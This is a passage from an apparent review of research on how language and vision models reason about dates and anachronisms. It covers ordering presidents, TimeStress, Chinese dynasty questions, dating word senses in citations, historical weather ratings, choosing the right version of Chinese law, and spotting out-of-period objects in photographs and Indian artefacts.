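Presidents are especially easy to order by copying from a dated list, because the whole sequence is short and famous. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested the reasoning models only on presidents. GPT-5's perfect scores therefore don't show that it could sort 100 twentieth-century events, for which there is no standard list to recite.

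### Filtering before sorting

Many real requests require a model to choose the relevant items before it orders them. An instruction to use only information from before 2016, common in tests of forecasting, is a filter of this kind. To study this step, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman gave models all 43 presidents and asked them to select those who met a condition and then put them in order. They ran 100 trials for each condition and counted how often the model selected exactly the right names:

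| Model | First name begins with A, B or C (8 names) | Born in Ohio or Virginia (15 names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 also put all its selections in the right order.

GPT-4.1's failures here had little to do with chronology. On the first condition, it often applied the letters to surnames, so it included Joe Biden in 90 trials and Martin Van Buren in 88. On the second, it added James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore every time, although neither was born in Ohio or Virginia. The study's date check covered the years presidents took office but not their birthplaces, so GPT-4.1 may have lacked some of that information.

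When the researchers supplied the 15 names from Ohio and Virginia, GPT-4.1 returned a perfect list in 44% of trials and Claude with extended thinking did so in 82%. Claude's result is close to the 85% that the appendix reports for lists of 15, which is a reason to trust the appendix over the main text. When Claude had to find the same names itself, its score rose to 97%. The researchers suggest that checking each name against the condition gave it a more carefully prepared list to sort.

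### Inventions and overlapping lives

For the anachronism test, GPT-4.1 had to label statements such as "Barack Obama used generative AI while president" as possible or not possible. It got at least 98% right in batches of six and of twenty. (The study's figures for batches of ten are identical to those in its table for a different task, so they may be a copying error.)

These judgements are easy because each requires comparing only two dates, the invention's first possible year and the end of the president's term. They are also easy because the study left out the doubtful cases, so in most of the remaining pairs the two dates are decades or centuries apart.

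The reported mistakes cluster around the introduction of photography. GPT-4.1 judged that John Quincy Adams could have been photographed as president, although his term was about ten years too early. It also judged that Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, who were in office from 1849 to 1853, could not have been. The prompt included a worked example in which Polk, Taylor's predecessor, could have appeared in a photograph. This implies that every later president could have too, so GPT-4.1 had the information it needed to accept Taylor and Fillmore.

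Some answers that the study marks as wrong may be correct. It counts GPT-4.1 as wrong for denying that Ulysses Grant used the White House telephone. But by the study's own dates, Grant left office in 1877 and the White House got a telephone in 1879, so the denial was correct. The Adams case depends on which date is used for the invention of photography. For this test the study dates practical photography to 1839, but its list of events for sorting dates the invention to 1826, during Adams's term. Under the earlier date, the same rule would make the photograph possible.

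GPT-4.1 also answered that William Henry Harrison could not have travelled by railway as president. Trains were running in 1841, but Harrison was in office for only a month. The model may have answered this way because the journey was unlikely, even though the question was whether it was possible.

Overlapping lifetimes are harder. To find out whether several people were all alive at once, a model needs every birth and death. They overlapped if

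latest birth ≤ earliest death.

A model might be asked whether John Adams (1735–1826), Thomas Jefferson (1743–1826), Martin Van Buren (1782–1862) and Abraham Lincoln (1809–1865) were ever all alive at the same time. The latest birth is 1809 and the earliest death is 1826, so their lives overlapped for about 17 years. If George Washington replaces Adams, the answer becomes no, because Washington died in 1799, before Lincoln was born. The final step is still one comparison, but the model has to find the right two dates among eight.

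GPT-4.1 became less accurate as the groups grew, mainly because it said no to groups that did overlap:

| People in group | Correct when lives overlapped | Correct when they did not | Correct in mixed batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87–91% | 94–95% | 93–95% |
| 3 | 77–80% | 91–93% | 91% |
| 4 | 62–66% | 93–96% | 85–88% |

The ranges cover batches of six and ten questions. Results were similar for both batch sizes but got worse when each question involved more people.

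Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman attribute the decline to limited reasoning about several timelines, not to gaps in knowledge. That is plausible, but their date check did not include births and deaths. A single wrong death year can make the answer for a group wrong, and larger groups contain more of these errors. The study ran this test only on GPT-4.1. Rerunning it on GPT-5, with each birth and death checked first, would help separate the two explanations.

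### Tying a fact to its period

A model can know that Barack Obama was president but link that fact only weakly to the right years. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) measured how strong such links are. Their dataset, TimeStress, contains 2,003 well-known facts that were true for at least three years and stopped being true before 2021. Each fact has an average of 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones, given as years, months or full dates.

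The test compares probabilities without asking the model to judge anything. A model reads "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" and then the same question with "In 1998". It passes the comparison if

*p*("Barack Obama" | 2011) > *p*("Barack Obama" | 1998).

The win rate is the share of comparisons a model passes. A fact counts as robust only if the model passes all of them.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 open models, most of them from 2024. The five most robust had win rates between 72% and 83%, so they could clearly identify when facts were true to some extent. But the best model, the instruction-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, was robust on only 6% of the facts, and most of the others were robust on no more than 2%.

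The 6% robustness figure is less bad than it sounds. If every right date is compared with every wrong date of the same precision, an average fact involves about 270 comparisons. A model with an independent 99% chance of winning each comparison would win all of them, and so count as robust, on only about 7% of facts. The win rate better shows how often a model goes wrong, and robustness is useful mainly for finding which facts it gets wrong.

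Even on facts they usually date correctly, models sometimes prefer a date far from the true period. Ammar Khodja and colleagues took facts for which a model preferred the correct date in at least 95% of comparisons, and measured how far the wrong dates it preferred were from the middle of the true period. In 9% of cases, the distance was at least three times the length of the period. For Obama's eight years in office, that means 1988 or earlier, or 2037 or later, a mistake that a person who knew when he was president would not make. Such distant dates make up nearly half of the wrong dates in the set, so models are still much better at rejecting them than at rejecting near misses.

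Models also failed when dates were more detailed. A fact that is true throughout 2011 is also true in May 2011. But when one of the five most robust models passed every comparison at one level of precision, it still failed at least one at another level in 38% of cases. Explaining in the prompt how knowledge of a fact carries over from years to months and days reduced this only to 32%.

TimeStress measures the probability a model assigns to a fixed answer, so the model can't write down dates first. It is a good test of the associations stored in a model's weights, but a poor guide to how a reasoning model would answer. It is also impractical for the many commercial models whose developers don't provide these probabilities.

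### Chinese dynasties

Presidents and twentieth-century events appear often in English text. *Benchmarking Temporal Reasoning and Alignment Across Chinese Dynasties* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a much longer span, from about 2100 BC to 1912, with 8,750 questions in Chinese. The questions draw on more than 4,700 people, places, foods, literary allusions and traditional arts.

In one question, the model must find the errors in a scene with the poets Li Bai and Bai Juyi, a zither called the guqin, and chilli peppers. Li Bai died in 762 and Bai Juyi was born in 772, so they could not have met. The guqin is much older than both poets, but according to the benchmark, chilli peppers in China date to the Ming dynasty, centuries after either poet. A model needs the dates of all four to work out which could have appeared together.

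DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored highest, at 64% overall. It correctly judged whether a scene was plausible 77% of the time and put things in the right order 58% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 71% on questions about one item to 46% on questions about four or more. Questions about neighbouring dynasties were harder than questions about distant ones, as with the near misses around photography.

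Nearly all the models did worst at calculating how much time separated two people or events, and DeepSeek-R1 got only 24% of these questions right. Subtracting one year from another is easy for such a model, so wrong dates are the more likely cause. Calculating a gap requires both dates to be right, while approximate dates are often enough to put two things in order.

Reasoning helped less here than in sorting presidents. OpenAI's o1-preview, also a reasoning model, scored 48%, the same as GPT-4o answering directly. Asking GPT-4o to work step by step raised its overall score to 54% but lowered its score on long scripts with historical errors from 54% to 32%. Wang and colleagues did not first test each model on the dates involved, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge of Chinese history as much as poor reasoning. Providing search results only moderately improved the scores of most models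 they tried.

### Which of these tests are solved

| Test | Does it make sure the model has the dates? | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench anachronisms | No | 69% (average of 12 models) |
| Sorting presidents | Yes | 100% (GPT-5) |
| Filtering and sorting presidents | Years in office, but not birthplaces | 100% (GPT-5) |
| Presidents and inventions | Years in office, but not inventions | 98% or more (GPT-4.1) |
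| Four overlapping lifetimes | No | 85–88% in mixed batches (GPT-4.1) |
| TimeStress | No | 6% of facts without error (Gemma 2 27B) |
| Chinese dynasties | No | 64% (DeepSeek-R1) |

Sorting presidents is solved, with or without a filter, as long as the model reasons before answering. Judging whether a president could have used an invention is close to solved even without reasoning, at least with the doubtful cases removed. The other results don't show whether current models would pass, because the newest models in any of these studies date from 2025, and the newest in the TimeStress and dynasties tests are older.

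GPT-5's success with presidents may not carry over to other problems. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) asked 13 models to find every date that fits a set of clues, such as a historical event, the president in office, a Chinese zodiac year and a day of the week. Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55% of the 600 puzzles. When the researchers replaced the events and other factual clues with explicit dates, it solved 85%. About two thirds of its failures therefore came from trouble finding the dates, and the rest from trouble combining the clues. Web search helped, but usually less than supplying the dates. Park and colleagues found that supplying dates helped GPT-4o far more with their doctored photographs, but they also named the object to look for.

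Telling GPT-5 to reason in detailed steps lowered its score from 55% to 47%. The model already reasons before it answers, and Wang and Dong's original prompt had asked it to think step by step. Asking for still more steps in the prompt may therefore not help, even though turning on a model's reasoning phase can make a great difference.

A new test should check each date separately and then repeat the questions with the dates supplied. It should include cases a few years either side of a boundary, with a source for each boundary date, because both the models and the answer keys go wrong there. It should use material that doesn't appear in a well-known list the model could have memorized. It should be run at the reasoning setting users will have, since GPT-5 ordered ten presidents correctly in 40% of trials at one setting and in all of them at another.

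## Checking whether an old source can be evidence for a later word, idea or rule

A model that can put two dates in order may still cite a source that is too old for its claim. For example, William Buckland described the bones of Megalosaurus, a large extinct reptile, in 1824, but Richard Owen didn't name the dinosaurs until 1842. Buckland's paper is good evidence about an animal now called a dinosaur, but it can't show who coined the word or what people first meant by it, so citing it for either would be an anachronism error.

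The error is easy to miss because the source is real and on the right topic. In *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, Zichert and Simons (2026) review how historians of science use language models. They warn that most current models "risk projecting contemporary meanings into earlier texts" because developers did not train them with historical questions in mind.

### The check in four steps

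1. Date the source, then the edition. A modern reprint of an 1850 book may have a new preface, notes and chapter headings, and authors can revise an online paper years after first posting it. A word that appears only in the added material dates from the edition.
2. Date the first attestation of the word. Search the source itself for the word, including its plural, its abbreviation and older spellings. Then look for earlier uses in a historical dictionary or a collection of dated texts.
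3. Date the first attestation of the sense. The "computer" in a letter from 1750, for instance, is no evidence about machines.
4. Decide whether the claim is about the word or the thing. An older source can support a claim about the thing if its description fits.

| Claim | What the source must contain | Can the source be older than the word? |
|---|---|---|
| This author coined the word | The word, with no earlier use elsewhere | No |
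| People then used the word in this sense | The word in that sense | No |
| The thing existed then | A description that fits the thing | Yes |
| This author had the idea | The essential parts of the idea, under any name | Yes |

If the source contains the word but a dictionary gives a later date for the word's first known use, the dictionary is out of date and the source is still usable. The earliest known use shows only that the word existed by then, and an older use may turn up.

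### Evidence for a thing that had no name yet

Climate historians routinely apply terms that are newer than their sources. In 1984 Christian Pfister introduced a seven-point scale for rating the temperature of a month from written records. A chronicler of the 1540s could not have known about the scale, but a report of ice on the river in April is still evidence for a low rating. The historian only has to give what the chronicler described first, then present the rating as the historian's own judgement.

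This works because Pfister's scale has a definition. If a modern idea is defined vaguely, almost any old text can be read as a forerunner of it, so it helps to list the idea's essential features before reading the source.

Similarly, Bose (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Philosophical Knowledge Graphs*, records the "earliest documented attestation" of each idea in Indian philosophy. Bose makes no claim about an idea's origin, because people may have held it long before any surviving text mentions it. Bose gives each source an early and a late date and grades the dating as well-established, approximate or contested. The Rigveda, for instance, is dated 1500 to 1200 BCE, graded approximate. When the ranges of two sources overlap, the dates can't settle which came first.

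The source that mentions an idea most often may be much later than the first source to describe it. Bose examined a database that assigns each idea to the school that mentions it most in the surviving texts. It assigned *moksha*, or liberation from the cycle of rebirth, to the Advaita Vedanta school, which Bose dates from 788 CE. The earliest systematic account Bose found is in Jain sources, about 1,288 years older. Advaita texts survive in large numbers, while many Buddhist manuscripts from the same period were lost with the monasteries that held them. Bose studied a database, not a language model, but models also learn from whatever text survives. A model may therefore connect an idea most readily with whoever wrote the most about it, even if someone else wrote about it first.

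### "Large language model" and the papers of 2017 and 2021

Suppose someone asks where the term "large language model" comes from, and a model cites two well-known papers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that ever larger models carried risks that developers were neglecting.

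The dates of both sources are clear. The first paper appeared in June 2017, and the second at a conference in March 2021.

Vaswani and colleagues do not use the phrase "large language model" in their 2017 paper. They mention "language modeling" and "recurrent language models" when they discuss earlier work, and they test their own design on translation and on analysing the grammar of sentences. Bender and colleagues usually write "large LMs" and never "LLM". But they use the full phrase in a table caption, "Overview of recent large language models", and it appears in the titles of two works in their reference list. These are a 2020 paper about extracting training data from models and *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007).

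The 2021 paper therefore can't be the origin of the phrase, which was in print at least 14 years earlier. The 2007 title may not be the origin either, because "language model" was already a technical term and someone could have added "large" to it before then. Finding the earliest use in print would take a search of older conference proceedings.

The meaning of "large language model" has changed. The model that Brants and colleagues built in 2007 was an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences. According to Bender and colleagues, it contained 1.8 trillion of these sequences. Zichert and Simons use "LLM" for neural language models built on the Transformer, which dates from 2017, so no earlier model fits their definition. The 12 models in the 2021 table include BERT and GPT-3, so by then the phrase covered Transformer models.

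The idea of predicting text from probabilities is much older than either paper. Bender and colleagues trace it to Claude Shannon in 1949, while Jones (2025) gives 1948 in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. The dates probably differ because Shannon's theory came out as a journal article in 1948 and as a book in 1949.

| Claim | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The 2017 paper coined "large language model" | False, because the phrase isn't in it |
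| The 2021 paper coined it | False, because it cites earlier titles that contain the phrase |
| The 2017 paper introduced the design that later large language models use | True, although the paper is older than this sense of the phrase |
| Large language models existed in 2007 | True of n-gram models, false of Transformer models |

Whether Vaswani and colleagues built a large language model depends on the definition. Their two main translation models had 65 million and 213 million weights, and the smallest model in the 2021 table has 66 million, so size alone would not exclude them. However, the translation models learned only to translate, from pairs of sentences in two languages rather than from general text.

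Jones was replying to someone who had written that LLMs "arrived" between one and two decades earlier. That is right for the phrase, which was at least 18 years old by then, but Transformer models were at most eight years old. Jones pointed out that neither the 2017 paper nor the 2021 paper uses the term "LLM". This is true of the abbreviation, but a reader could easily conclude that both papers also lack the full phrase, which appears in the 2021 table caption. A search should therefore cover both the phrase and the abbreviation, and include captions and references.

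### Obsolete words in a thesaurus from 1911

Three studies from 2026 measured how much models modernize old material. None of them tested models on finding a source for a later term, so they are only indirect evidence about the citation error.

*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Boudourides, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini could reconstruct the 1911 edition of *Roget's Thesaurus*. The book sorts English words under about 1,000 headings, such as "Greatness" and "Brown". Boudourides picked 30 headings at random and asked the model for the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs under each one. A word counted as recovered only if it matched the original exactly.

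The 30 headings contained 2,758 words and phrases, including 262 marked as obsolete. The model recovered 269 of the 2,496 unmarked ones (10.8%) and none of the obsolete ones. At the same rate, it would have recovered about 28 obsolete ones, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The instructions are a more likely explanation for the missing obsolete words. The prompt asked for 10 to 20 items per list, but the headings in the sample had an average of 92 words and phrases each. A person who knew the whole book would probably also fill a short list with familiar words and leave out the obsolete ones. The result shows which words the model chose, but the model could still have information about the others. Researchers could check by asking it for the obsolete words directly.

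Boudourides describes the marked words as already obsolete in 1911, but cites a 1991 digital version of Roget's thesaurus for the marks. If the transcribers added them, some of the words the model missed may have gone out of use after 1911. The model's preference for current vocabulary would remain.

In a second test, which did not depend on the marks, Boudourides compared how common the words are in present-day English. The test used a logarithmic scale on which each extra point means ten times as common. The median was 3.56 for the recovered words and 3.35 for the missed ones, so a typical recovered word is about 1.6 times as common today as a typical missed one. The difference is small but in the same direction as in the first test.

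The thesaurus lists words for right-handedness and the right-hand side, such as "dexter" and "starboard", under "Dextrality". The model recovered none of the listed words and gave words for manual skill instead, such as "deftness" and "nimble". Boudourides treats this as the clearest case of present-day vocabulary replacing the old. But "dexterity" had meant skill for centuries by 1911, so the model may have confused a rare word with a more common one.

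### Old weather reports

In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six models 702 weather quotations, mostly in German, dating from 1500 to 2000. The models had to rate the temperature on Pfister's scale, which runs from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) relative to a local historical baseline. Creanga and Dinu subtracted the experts' rating for the month from the model's, so a positive number means the model's answer was too warm. They fitted a straight line to see how this error changed with the year of the quotation.

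| Model | 1500s | 1850–1899 | 1900–1949 | 1950–2000 | Change per century | Change per century, dates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.33 | +0.60 | +1.01 | +0.81 | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.53 | +0.50 | +0.59 | +0.21 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | −0.48 | +0.26 | +0.59 | +0.11 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.68 | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.52 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
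| Qwen3.7-Plus | −0.30 | +0.33 | +0.64 | +0.28 | +0.20 | Not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6-Fast | −0.55 | +0.20 | +0.66 | +0.29 | +0.26 | Not tested |

The more recent the quotation, the warmer the models' ratings were compared with the experts'. The study's subtitle, "LLMs Overestimate Historical Warmth", best describes the results for early twentieth-century quotations. All six models rated quotations from before 1800 too cold on average.

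The effect is consistent but small, with the year explaining only about 1% to 5% of the variation in the errors. The 300 quotations from before 1900 include equal numbers from cold, neutral and warm months in each period, but the 402 later ones do not. If a model tends to give middling answers whatever it reads, a run of cold months will make its ratings look too warm. The earlier quotations avoid most of this problem and still show the trend, with the average error rising by 0.6 to 1.0 points in every model between the 1500s and 1850–1899.

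Some of the errors arise largely because the experts rated whole months, while a quotation may describe a single event. The experts rated July 1983 +3 because the month was very hot, but Gemini rated a report of a flood that month around −1. A flood report may contain no sign of heat. Other errors are harder to explain this way, such as Gemini's rating of +2.5 for a report of an ice jam in January 1942.

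Creanga and Dinu suggest that the models apply a present-day assumption that the world has warmed. To test whether the models were using the dates in the quotations, they replaced every four-digit year with a placeholder, deleted phrases such as "Anno Domini" and ran four of the models again. The trend hardly changed, which they take as support for the view that the models apply the assumption whatever the date.

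This conclusion goes a little too far. An assumption that affected every quotation equally would make all the ratings too warm by a similar amount, so the trend must come from something that changes over the centuries. The spelling, place names and style of reporting were still in the text, and any of them could reveal its age. Words for weather may also have changed in strength, so that a "severe" frost in 1550 was not the same as one in 1950. Global warming also does not easily explain the last column of dates, since all six models' ratings became less warm relative to the experts' after 1950.

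For anyone using a model to rate old weather reports, the size of its errors matters more than how well its ratings correlate with the experts'. Gemini and a simple method based on word counts both had a correlation of 0.32 with the experts' ratings, but Gemini's average error was almost twice as large, at 1.72 points against 0.90. Adding three similar quotations with their correct ratings to the prompt reduced Gemini's average error to 1.44 points.

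### New law for old cases

A court usually has to apply the law that was in force when the relevant events happened, even if a newer version has since replaced it. A dispute that reaches court in 2023 over a loan guarantee from 2016 may therefore fall under the law of 2016. But some new provisions also apply to earlier events, for example where the old law had a gap.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Chinese civil cases. China's Civil Code came into force in 2021 and replaced several older laws. The researchers collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the older laws and half the Code. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. Each run used 100 cases from each half, and the researchers repeated the test with four different samples.

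The score is the number of provisions for which the model chose the same version as the court, divided by the number that either of them chose. If a court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law, and the model chose one correctly but gave the Civil Code version of the other, the model would score 0.5.

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Using the Civil Code where an older law applied made up 69% to 94% of each model's errors, and the opposite mistake made up at most 14%. The high scores on new cases are weak evidence of legal reasoning, because a model that ignored the dates and always chose the Code would also do well on them.

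The models did have much of the knowledge they needed. When Huang and colleagues asked them whether each of 50 provisions came from the Code or an older law, the models got 88% to 100% right. On 16 questions about when the Code applies to earlier events, every model scored above 80%.

Next, the researchers added a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively. It didn't include any rule for choosing a version. These are the scores on old-law cases:

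| Model and setting | No reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 0.237 | 0.416 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.148 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 0.020 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 0.292 | 0.264 |

The reminder helped most when a model reasoned before answering. Reasoning without the reminder improved GPT-5.4's score, made almost no difference to Claude's and lowered Qwen3-30B's from 0.292 to 0.020, apparently because a model can reason at length about the wrong version of a law.

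The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate experiment, where the researchers ran the models themselves, Qwen3-235B scored 0.524 with the same reminder. The researchers also compared the prompts on old-law cases, where any shift towards older law raises the score. Anyone adopting such a reminder would need to check that it does not lead the model to apply repealed laws to new cases.

### Why models might favour the present

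One explanation is that present-day usage dominates the training data. This fits the thesaurus result well, since the words that the model recovered are more common today, but Boudourides offers it only as a hypothesis. A direct test would compare the model with one trained only on text from before 1911. (Models of that kind, and attempts to make modern models write like people of the past, come up later.)

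This explanation is less convincing for the legal errors. The older Chinese laws had been in force for many years, the Contract Law since 1999, so a lot of text must discuss them, though nobody has counted how much of it the nine models learned from. The preference for current law could also come from post-training, because people who ask an assistant about a law usually want the current version.

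Old text may also be harder for models to process. Creanga and Dinu accept that archaic spelling and occasional passages in French and Latin could account for part of their result. Random misreadings would not make all six models' ratings for the 1500s too cold, but this could happen if, for instance, the models recognised old words for frost more easily than old words for mild weather. Difficult text can't explain the other two results, because the thesaurus prompts didn't include any passages from 1911 and all the legal cases come from judgments written between 2022 and 2024.

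A third possibility is that the prompts lacked the necessary dates. The weather study counts against this, because removing dates hardly changed the trend. In the legal study, the facts of each case included the timing of events, and a reminder to use it was often enough to raise the score. Boudourides used one fixed prompt, so we can't tell from the thesaurus study whether emphasizing the year more would have helped.

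The legal study gives the clearest evidence because it tested the models' knowledge separately. It suggests that models often know the relevant dates and rules but choose the current version of the law without checking it. When the researchers added reminders, four models they examined more closely also became less certain of their next word where they discussed versions of the law. This is consistent with the models considering alternatives but doesn't prove that they were.

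A similar reminder may help with old sources, although of the three results, only the legal one supports this. A user could write: "Before you cite a source for a term, give the source's date, the earliest use of the term in this sense that you can find, and the sentence in the source that contains the term. If the source does not contain the term, say what it describes instead." The user should then search the source for that sentence, because a model can make up a quotation.

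## Testing whether a model notices objects out of their period in pictures

A written test question names the object and usually the date, but a picture names neither. Suppose a model sees a German street photograph from about 1905 in which someone has inserted a golf cart. To notice the problem, it has to:

1. recognise the golf cart
2. know roughly when golf carts first existed
3. work out when the photograph was taken, unless the question gives the date
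4. compare the two dates.

A wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), which covers picture questions in general, separates perceptual failures, where the model misses the relevant evidence, from process failures, where it picks up the evidence but gives an answer that does not follow from it. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same question about pairs of pictures that differ in the evidence, as *See, Think, Use* (2026) does.

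The second step is much harder for some objects than for others. *A Matter of Time* (Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer, 2025) tested 37 models that score how well a picture matches a sentence. It compared each picture with sentences such as "Was built in the year 1985", one for every year from 1700 to 2024, and took the year in the best-matching sentence as the model's answer. One of the best models was off by less than three years on average for cars and mobile phones, but by 33 years for musical instruments. This is partly because the phones span only 40 years and the instruments almost 300.

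### Modern objects in old photographs

Park and colleagues published AnachroBench in November 2026. They started with 8,456 archive photographs taken between 1870 and 1929 in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, France, Russia, Korea, China and Japan. A Gemini model removed disturbing pictures and those without clear signs of their period, which left 3,489. For each picture, a model chose one of 45 modern objects that would look natural in the scene, and another model painted it in. Two people then checked every result for mistakes in scale, placement and style. The benchmark contains the 1,600 doctored pictures that both accepted, each paired with its original.

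Models answer two yes-or-no questions about each picture in a pair. The first is whether the object is there. The second is whether the scene is consistent with a given country and period, so the model does not have to date the photograph itself. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both pictures right, so a model can't score by always saying yes. A third score is the share of doctored pictures that the model judged inconsistent, counting only those in which it saw the object.

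The first two columns of the table are averages over all 1,600 pairs, calculated from the published results for each country. The last column comes from a control with 572 pictures, into which the researchers had inserted objects that fit the period.

| Model | Object question, both pictures right | Consistency question, both pictures right | Rejected a modern object it had seen | Accepted a fitting object it had seen |
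|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 81.6% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 80.4% | 92.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.8% | 55.8% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| CogVLM2 19B | 77.9% | 50.3% | 63.7% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 92.6% | 20.2% | 22.8% | Not reported |
| People (320 pairs) | 99.2% | 88.2% | 88.9% | Not reported |

Llama 3.2 11B was the best of the 18 models at detecting the objects, but it accepted more than three quarters of the doctored scenes in which it had detected one. GPT-4o accepted about a quarter of these scenes, and the Gemini models accepted less than a tenth. The Gemini models did slightly better than people on these scenes, but people did better on whole pairs.

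Claude rejected more of the modern objects than GPT-4o, but it also rejected 16% of the fitting ones in the control. GPT-4o rejected almost none of the fitting objects, so nearly all its mistakes were modern objects it accepted. Averaging the last two columns gives 87% for GPT-4o and 83% for Claude.

Gemini models also helped to build the test, which could have given them an advantage. Park and colleagues therefore had an OpenAI image model redo some of the insertions, and people accepted 432 of the new pairs. The two Gemini models again came first, rejecting about 95% of the modern objects they had seen. Their lead therefore probably did not depend on Gemini's painting style, but a Gemini model had chosen the photographs and objects.

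In a separate test on the 84 hard pairs, each model saw the original photograph and chose its country and period from three options each. GPT-4o got both right for 56 photographs, but it rejected only 24 of the doctored versions when asked about them separately. It must therefore have accepted at least 32 doctored pictures whose setting it could identify. The minimum is 31 for Llama 3.2 11B and three for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 65 settings and rejected 69 doctored pictures, so its figures don't imply any such cases. These numbers overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers chose pairs that at least four of six models had got wrong.

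Results also varied by object. Averaged over the 18 models, the score on the object question was 96% for helicopters and 93% for traffic cones. But when the models had detected the object, they rejected 60% of the scenes with helicopters and only 20% of those with traffic cones. The models may have poor information about when traffic cones were introduced, or they may not treat such an ordinary object as evidence of a date.

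Unlike the test on ordering presidents, AnachroBench never asks for the dates on their own first, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

### Dating real artefacts from India

In AnachroBench, a single object is enough to determine the answer. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem called cultural anachronism, the tendency to interpret a historical object through materials, concepts or cultural ideas from the wrong period. For example, a model might describe an ancient Indian sculpture in the vocabulary of nineteenth-century European art.

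The TAB-VLM benchmark came out in May 2026. It has 600 multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of six categories, and draws on 1,600 Indian artefacts from prehistory to the present. The models receive pictures of the artefacts without catalogue information. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the ten models, with 58.7% overall against 12.8% for random guessing.

| Category | What the model has to do | Random guessing | GPT-5.2 |
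|---|---|---|---|
| Material availability | Choose every listed material that did not yet exist | 6.25% | 92.1% |
| Style and period | Choose an artefact's period from four | 25% | 65.0% |
| Odd one out | Find the one artefact of four from a different period | 25% | 57.1% |
| Manufacturing technique | Choose every listed technique that already existed | 6.25% | 56.0% |
| Period grouping | Find the three artefacts of five from the same period | 10% | 45.2% |
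| Chronological order | Put four artefacts in order of age | 4.2% | 37.2% |

A model may not need to examine the pictures closely to get the high score for materials. Some of the wrong materials are obvious, such as plastic for an ancient object, and a model could pick them out as soon as it saw that the object was old. Running these questions without the pictures would show how much the pictures contribute.

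The ordering score is low partly because one misplaced artefact makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-4o got about 30% of the orders exactly right, but its average Kendall's tau was 0.62, which means it put about 81% of the pairs in the right order. Some mistakes came from judging age by wear. For example, GPT-5.2 placed a well-preserved Bronze Age seal after a weathered sculpture that was well over a thousand years younger.

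Ranjan and colleagues also examined 96 of GPT-4o's wrong answers, 16 from each category, to find out which step had failed. They report that 63% were failures to compare artefacts, 29% were gaps in knowledge and 8% were misreadings of the picture. However, their breakdown by category implies different totals of about 38 failures of comparison (40%), 46 gaps in knowledge (48%) and 12 misreadings (13%). Their conclusion that comparison is the main obstacle is therefore uncertain. In both sets of figures, few of the errors came from misreading the picture.

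### Whether larger models do better

Ranjan and colleagues describe the weakness as a significant limitation "regardless of model size". Their results allow four comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same generation. In each cell, the smaller model's score comes first.

| Models | Overall | Material availability | Chronological order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 2B and 7B | 19.7% / 32.8% | 15.2% / 70.7% | 1.3% / 16.7% |
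| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | 29.0% / 42.6% | 25.4% / 69.0% | 11.5% / 14.0% |
| InternVL3, 2B and 8B | 30.5% / 36.2% | 45.0% / 59.0% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o | 47.2% / 50.4% | 89.0% / 85.3% | 34.0% / 30.7% |

The larger model had a higher overall score every time, so size does help. The claim is right only in the weaker sense that no model in the study was large enough to solve the problem. The claim has more support in the case of chronological order, where the larger model was clearly better in only one of the four comparisons. But the open models are all small, with at most eight billion weights, and OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its models, so the study can't show how much more a further increase in size would help.

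Larger models did not always do better on AnachroBench either. The 4B version of Google's Gemma 3 rejected 11% of the modern objects it had detected, while the 12B and 27B versions each rejected 47%. LLaVA 1.5 did slightly worse at 13B than at 7B. Training also matters, since Qwen2.5-VL 7B beat the older Qwen2-VL 7B by ten points on TAB-VLM. Neither benchmark tested a model newer than December 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

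### Modern objects in generated pictures

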